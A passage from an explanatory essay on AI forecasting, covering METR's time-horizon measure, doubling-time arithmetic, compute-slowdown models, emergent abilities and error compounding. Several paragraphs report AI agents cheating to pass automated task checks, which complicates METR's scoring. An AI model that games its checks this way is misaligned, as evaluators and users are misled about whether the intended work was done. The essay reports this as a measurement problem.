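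The revised requirement therefore shifted the date more than the revised growth rate did, although the evidence for it was much weaker. Crox acknowledged that the figure of 2.5 per cent was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent reasonable. His approach still improves on a comparison with the brain, because it starts from tasks that existing models can do and researchers can refine the estimate as models improve. But the distance from those tasks to full automation remains a guess, and they may be a poor guide to how difficult the rest are.

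Experience has so far ruled out only the lowest of Cotra's values. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the computation of the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and the model is not transformative in her sense. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, still two orders of magnitude below the lowest neural-network anchor. At the same rate, developers would reach that anchor around 2028 and the highest neural-network anchor around 2035. If they pass both without producing transformative AI, Cotra's central anchors will have been too low, however well she predicted the growth in computing power.

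## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Forecasters can avoid estimating required compute by extrapolating a trend in ability itself. To do this, they need a measure of ability that has grown steadily and whose units let them state a target. The best-known is METR's *50% time horizon*, the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. It has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period. But forecasters must still decide what task length AI needs to reach, and METR's measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks.

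### How METR measures the horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the original set ranged from one second to 16 hours of work. METR's web page tracking the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR relies on expert estimates or on how long its own quality checks took.

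METR then runs each agent six times on every task. The tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can take the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

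where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and s determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points imply that s is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a 17 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task and would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

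The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

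METR's timings probably overstate how long the same work would take someone who already knows the project, because the people it hires start with little or no background, like a freelancer or a new employee. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Values and doubling times

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January, based on 228 tasks instead of the original 170. The table gives these estimates for five models, followed by two later results. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the January values for those models are slightly too high.

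| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
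| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The January revision gives doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, sevenfold and 17-fold a year, respectively.

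The new tasks explain only part of the speed-up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the older estimates and found a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

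METR published further results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

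### The choice of a target

Extrapolating a horizon to a date takes the same kind of division as extrapolating compute:

**time to the target = log₂(target horizon / present horizon) × doubling time**

The number of doublings needed to reach a given task length is the base-2 logarithm of that length divided by the current one. Sixteen hours is a convenient starting point because METR considered its January tasks unreliable above that level. From there, a working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is seven.

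| Doubling time | Period it describes | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 196 days | 2019–2025 | 22 months | 45 months |

Extrapolating from the spring of 2026 gives dates from early 2027 to about the beginning of 2030. The choice of target affects the date about as much as the choice of trend. Changing the target from month-long to year-long tasks roughly doubles the wait at either the fastest or the slowest rate, and so does switching from the fastest rate to the slowest.

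METR's data can narrow down the rate, but not which horizon marks an important change. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. One of his milestones is an automated coder, roughly an AI that could take over the programming work at an AI company. He has cut the horizon he requires for it from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the milestone forward by five months at the fast rate and ten at the slow one, without any change in the measured trend. His more recent view, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), is that the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, "will be happening in 2027 after all".

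A shorter horizon may be enough if people can divide long projects into independent parts. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Debugging a complicated system is different because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Whether an AI needs a horizon of a month or several years to take over a job depends on how much of the work resembles debugging, which METR's trend does not measure.

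Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans based on long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help. A project of two working weeks, or 80 hours, is 2.3 doublings above 16 hours, which takes about seven months at the fast rate and 15 at the slow one. Such a target can be useful even if nobody knows how much further AI is from full automation, because passing it only prompts a review.

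The forecaster also has to choose a level of reliability. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was about 5.5 times its 80 per cent horizon, a gap of roughly 2.5 doublings. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels. If the gap stays the same, models will reach 80 per cent reliability on tasks of a given length seven to 16 months after they reach 50 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate may be enough where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, but not where the failure of a month-long project would go unnoticed until the end.

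Any target also applies only to a particular kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so AI may reach a horizon of one working month in software years before it does in another occupation.

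Forecasts that extrapolate the horizon's growth have recently been too low. In January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her estimate slightly because growth might have accelerated. By March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. A year of doubling every 89 days would have taken the horizon from five hours to nearly 90.

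A related forecast, of how long a task models can complete without first writing out their reasoning, failed by a wider margin. Researchers using data up to April 2026 made a median forecast that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model had almost reached the top of the test, but even its lower bound of eight minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

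### What happens to the trend if compute slows

Extending the horizon avoids the question of how much compute an ability requires, but the trend may still depend on growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected the two with a simple model. They began with

horizon = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. If 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, then

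growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means a continuous percentage rate. The next equation describes how researchers improve algorithms. They need compute for experiments, E, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth of A = constant × Eᵐ / Aⁿ

where m and n are positive constants. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at which Aⁿ keeps pace with Eᵐ. Slower growth in A would make the fraction rise and speed A up again, while faster growth would make the fraction fall. The settled rate is

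growth of A = (m/n) × growth of E

If developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting into the earlier equation gives

**growth of horizon = γ × (1 + m/n) × growth of research compute**

Both the horizon and research compute grew at nearly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so γ must have been constant too if the model is correct. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold, its exponential growth rate would halve, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to 14.

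The history alone can't confirm this, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will appear proportional on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, compute explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation.

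The line levelled off somewhat among the largest models, which may reflect how the developers trained them. Meta used the same amount of text for small and large versions of Llama, so the large ones probably had too little data. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two model families. If the levelling off is real, extra compute will produce smaller gains in future than their forecast assumes.

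They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at the historical rate. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. As with required compute, more demanding targets are delayed longer when growth slows.

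Ho's survey mentions that AI systems improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the model. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, while training compute usually grew fivefold. At those rates, a halt in training compute growth should have cut horizon growth by more than half, even if experiments kept expanding as before. But horizons grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, according to Greenblatt's figures. Developers may have shifted compute from large training runs to experiments, which would violate the model's assumption of fixed proportions. Newer AI systems also use more inference compute, which the model leaves out.

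The forecast's main model also assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms, so more or better researchers, whether people or AI systems, can't speed up progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more compute. The researchers acknowledge this and add labour as a second input in an appendix. If labour and compute grow at similar rates, the result is the same. But if AI systems do the research and their contribution grows faster than compute, the horizon can grow faster than the formula predicts.

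There is some evidence that this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

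If that guess is right, a forecast based only on compute already omits the main reason progress at Anthropic has accelerated. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The acceleration is also less obvious in public models. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The case for a lasting change depends on scores from unreleased models.

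### Where the measurements are weakest

METR's measurements show that the horizon has grown quickly, but they become much less precise at the lengths forecasters care about. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. To locate the point where success falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes most of the available tasks, many different curves fit the results about equally well.

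The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. In a forecast of month-long tasks from this result alone, uncertainty about the starting point would therefore matter more than whether the target was 16 hours or a month. For this reason, Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the figure of 12 hours literally.

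Longer tasks also raise the problem of cheating, in which an agent obtains a passing score without doing the intended work. Evaluators can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure, or exclude it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained three incompatible values depending on how it scored cheating. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the checking program, while counting it as failure measures how often a user would get the intended result. A model that cheats could still be able to do the task honestly, but excluding its cheating runs leaves fewer results for judging whether it can.

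Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when failed attempts were counted, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would move the forecast date for any fixed target by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The reanalysis could not test whether METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

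Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

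Leading models passed through that easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so growth rates measured over those years may exaggerate the underlying progress. But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, or one doubling roughly every 100 days. The easy range can't account for that later growth, although the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain.

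AI agents also do worse on real work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on its staff's use of AI, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The 50 per cent horizon for this work was therefore probably below three hours in October, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks in February. Some of the difference arises because METR uses people who don't know the project, and some because it prefers tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

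Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. By his account, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. That is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can delegate. But progress on real work was rapid at lower reliability. OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in the seven months from March, when they were 23 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 per cent for longer ones.

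Independent checks of the trend are scarce because so much of the evidence comes from METR. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample. Across seven systems that METR measured with both its old and new tasks, Costa found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without adjustment may therefore mistake a change of tasks for faster progress. Costa chose the systems himself and does not claim that they represent the whole field.

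Even less data is available for relating the horizon to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues do. Only seven of Costa's 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 systems whose developers had released the model files had compute estimates, but according to his records, METR had measured none of them. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The public therefore cannot compare growth in the horizon with growth in training compute for the newest leading models in the sample.

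## Do new abilities appear suddenly?

METR's time horizon averages over hundreds of tasks and has grown fairly steadily, but on individual tasks, language models have sometimes gone from near-total failure to reliable success from one model size to the next. If important abilities appear this suddenly, forecasters may not be able to predict them by testing smaller models. Many of the reported jumps depend on how researchers score the tests, but some remain when the scoring changes.

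### Three meanings of a threshold

Someone who expects AI to cross a "qualitative threshold" may mean that an ability will jump as models grow, that nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models, or that even a smooth gain will have new kinds of effects. None of these claims implies the others. Water turns to steam abruptly, but at a known temperature. A bridge that grows by a metre a day progresses predictably, but it becomes useful only when it reaches the far bank.

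The article usually cited for this idea is "More Is Different" (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson. He argued that large systems, from superconductors to living cells, follow organising principles that scientists cannot simply deduce from the laws for their parts. AI researchers often cite him when a test score jumps. But *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that his point concerns new descriptions. Engineers can use water's pressure and mass to predict how it flows without tracking individual molecules, and this doesn't require anything to change abruptly. Anderson's argument therefore supports the claim that growth can bring something new in kind, but not the claim that it arrives suddenly.

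### Jumps in test scores

Two papers from 2022 drew attention to sudden gains in language models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted the smooth fall in models' overall prediction error with abrupt improvements on particular tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted accuracy against scale for several model families and found that, on many tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over several sizes before rising steeply.

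Three-digit addition is a standard example. According to figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with six billion parameters answered 1 per cent of the problems correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion answered 80 per cent.

Wei and colleagues concluded from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true when the smaller models' scores stay at zero, because a flat line doesn't show that a rise will follow. But another measurement of the same models might have shown steady progress.

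### Changing the scoring rule

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University made that objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Most of the tests behind the reported jumps gave no partial credit. If an answer has n parts and a model gets each part right with probability x, its chance of a perfect answer is xⁿ. Even if x rises steadily, xⁿ stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

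The addition scores show how large the effect can be. If every answer has four digits and the model's errors on different digits are independent, the accuracy per digit is the fourth root of the reported score.

| Parameters | Whole answer correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 11 between the last two. On this measure, progress slows where the original score seemed to rise sharply. The large gap between model sizes of 13 and 175 billion parameters also makes the rise in the original score look more abrupt. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes this combination of a non-linear score and few data points as the core of Schaeffer's explanation.

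Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored models' answers with measures that give partial credit, such as the number of corrections needed to turn a wrong answer into the right one. Most of the jumps in performance became smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

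Small tests can hide early progress too. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Researchers need thousands of questions to distinguish such a model from one that cannot do the task at all.

### What partial credit leaves open

The jumps still matter, because users often need the whole answer to be right. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong person, and a program with one serious mistake may not run. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for such work would notice the rise from 8 to 80 per cent, even if accuracy per digit had improved gradually.

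Partial credit is also much easier to define after an ability has appeared. Counting correct digits is an obvious choice for addition, but it is less obvious what to count when the ability is finding a new kind of security flaw or running a research project. Once researchers know the result, they can usually find a measure that rose smoothly, because there are many to choose from, but a forecaster has to choose the measure in advance and know how it relates to success on the whole task.

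Some jumps also persist under smoother scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) and translation involving the phonetic alphabet among the tasks where performance still jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection by scoring partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams. It used three measures: accuracy, the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures the error in their assigned probabilities. All three began to improve only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level.

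This last finding could help forecasters, because scaling laws predict general prediction error well. If an ability appears at a known level of error, a developer can estimate the compute needed to reach that level. But the level is known only after someone has trained a model that crosses it, so the method works better for predicting when other developers will catch up than for predicting an ability no model yet has. Both exams are also multiple-choice, and a model's score on such exams may rise suddenly when it learns to answer in the required format.

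### Changes inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues think that most of this debate has little to do with emergence as other sciences use the term. They would use the word only when a network performs well because it has formed new, compact internal representations, much as pressure and mass summarise the motion of molecules. On this view, a sudden rise in scores might reflect ordinary learning, and real emergence could occur while scores rise smoothly. They find one unpublished result, on a type of network used for images, more persuasive than most because the statistical structure of the network's weights changed at the same point as its pattern of errors.

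Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, is more willing to call abilities emergent. He argues that a network's abilities belong to the whole system and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of individual neurons, whatever the test scores look like. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence differently, as the behaviour a model approaches as its size, data and training grow without limit. These definitions may help explain how networks work, but none of them gives the amount of compute at which a particular ability will appear.

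In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt reorganisation of a system. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for one in a model with 3.6 million parameters trained to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter. They tracked the length of the words it produced, the share that were real words and the variety of its vocabulary. These measures changed together early in training, as the output turned from fragments into words, while the usual error curve showed no break. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one small model and concerns a change during training, which need not correspond to a jump between models of different sizes.

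*Grokking* is a better-established case. Hong and Hong recount that researchers trained small networks on modular arithmetic, and the networks first memorised the training examples while failing on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly began to solve new problems. Later studies found that the internal structure behind the solution had been forming gradually while the test score stayed flat. A developer who could recognise such a structure in advance would have some warning, but the solution to modular arithmetic is far easier to recognise than an ability nobody has yet seen.

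### Differences between training runs

Developers usually train only one model at each size because large runs are expensive. A jump between two sizes may therefore be partly due to luck. Training starts from random weights, and Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion altered the result as much as choosing a new set of starting weights.

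Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size. One task was to add 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a general method, and others with the same design and data had not.

The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, as a typical single run would. But the share of successful models, which the researchers defined as those with more than 20 per cent accuracy, mostly grew gradually. Successful runs first appeared abruptly at a small size, well before most runs succeeded. There was also one real threshold, because models with a single layer never learned the general method, however wide they were.

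In a hypothetical example of how this affects forecasts, the chances of success at five model sizes are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. A developer who trains one model at each size will see the first success at the second, third or fourth size about 80 per cent of the time. Each developer would see a jump, but the model size at which it appeared would vary between developers.

The two clusters remained visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any part of the answer. This result counts against the view that strict scoring explains every jump, and also against the view that each ability appears at one fixed scale.

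The evidence from larger models is less direct. The researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of published language models, replaced some of the final components with random values and continued the training 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10 per cent of the data came from MMLU, the scores of the version with half a billion parameters fell into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at least 25 per cent. The clusters differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer in multiple-choice form, so the experiment shows that luck can affect when a skill appears, but not that it does so for harder abilities such as planning a long project.

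### How small errors compound

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores also applies to work with many steps. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. To find the length it completes half the time, set this equal to one half and take logarithms:

pⁿ = 1/2

n × ln p = −ln 2

**n = ln 2 / (−ln p)**

| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
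|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

For a small error rate, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, the 50% time horizon would double at the same intervals, much as METR has observed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests can make progress seem to stall. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

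The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. The last assumption matters most for sudden gains. If an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step learns to find and repair nine out of ten of its errors, its rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The longest task it can complete half the time then grows from 69 steps to 693, although it makes errors as often as before.

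The formula also shows how abrupt the change would be. Success on a long task is roughly exp(−n × error rate), so the error rate must fall about 22-fold, or about 4.4 halvings, for success to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. That factor is the same for tasks of any length, so longer tasks become feasible later but not more suddenly. If the error rate halved as fast as METR's horizon has doubled, an agent would go from usually failing at a task to usually completing it in 13 months at the rate since 2024, or 29 months at the longer-run rate. A change that fast could surprise an employer or a regulator, but regular testing could detect it while it was under way.

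### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete one-hour tasks half the time and two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Ord fitted the resulting curve to METR's original 170 tasks and judged by eye, without a formal statistical comparison, that it matched the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number.

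If agents failed at a constant rate, the 80 per cent horizon would be 32 per cent of the 50 per cent horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25 per cent, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The agreement is worse across models, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the 80 per cent horizon at between a sixth and a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than they would at a constant rate.

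People depart from the pattern even more. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the figures may simply combine people of different ability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. Another researcher had fitted a curve whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls as the task continues. The parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but its 99 per cent horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord therefore calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

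His new conclusion may also be wrong. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10 per cent. The initial average risk is 5.5 per cent per minute. After 30 minutes the agent has failed most of the riskier tasks, so the average risk among the tasks still running is only about 1.5 per cent. The failure rate appears to have fallen, although it is constant within each task.

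Ruiqi Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that METR's curves cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but repeated attempts at the same task can help. In his model, if the failure rate within each task is constant, two attempts at a task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a task twice as long. Two successes should be less likely than one success at the longer task if the failure rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

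Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, the results suggested that the rate rises at least part of the way through. The newer dataset gives weaker support for a rising rate. Attempts from separate batches suggested one for three of the five leading models he could test, but the effect disappeared for all ten leading models when he used only tasks that METR had timed people on. He also had to assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data cannot confirm.

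Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed difficulty by varying the length of a single task. They gave models a table that matched common words to numbers. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models performed the first step almost perfectly. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, was still correct in fewer than half its runs. At a constant 99 per cent reliability per turn, a fall to that level would have taken 69 turns.

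The models became less reliable as they went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Accuracy on the hundredth turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which performed almost perfectly when the record was correct. A model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a record full of errors makes further errors more likely. Versions that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when all their previous answers were wrong.

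Reasoning models also managed far more steps in a single turn. With 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could complete sums of up to 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models without reasoning failed beyond about six. If errors were independent, the GPT-5 result would imply a reliability of 99.99 per cent per step and the Gemini result 99.81 per cent. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish these two models, although GPT-5 could handle sums 18 times as long.

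The assumption of independent errors is therefore wrong for models without reasoning on this task. For current agents on real work, the evidence doesn't establish whether the failure rate rises, falls or stays constant. METR's curves show that average success changes gradually across tasks of mixed difficulty. If the curve has the shape estimated earlier for GPT-5, raising average success on tasks of a given length from 10 to 90 per cent takes nearly eight doublings of the horizon, or about two years at the fast rate and more than four at the slow one. Individual tasks may become feasible much more abruptly.

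### Hardware waiting for an idea

An ability can also appear suddenly in time even if it improves gradually with compute. This may happen if developers already have enough computing power for it but lack the right method. Researchers call the unused capacity a *hardware overhang*. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg analysed the possibility in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If software is the last obstacle to human-level AI, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing idea, so the longer the search takes, the more computing power will be available to the first working system.

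For example, suppose that an ability requires 10²⁴ FLOP and a new training method. If the method exists when the largest training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the ability will improve gradually from one model to the next. If the method arrives five years later and compute has grown fivefold a year, the largest run will already be about 3,000 times as big as necessary, so the first model to use the method may be much better than the minimum.

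An overhang would also let developers run many copies of a new system at once. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster could run about 80,000 systems that each used as much computation as Cotra's central estimate for the human brain. If someone discovered how to build such a system, there would be many of them from the start.

The main objection is that researchers need large experiments to find large improvements. Some methods, such as the transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale, so researchers could not recognise their full value until enough computing power existed. Hardware and ideas would then advance together, leaving little unused capacity.

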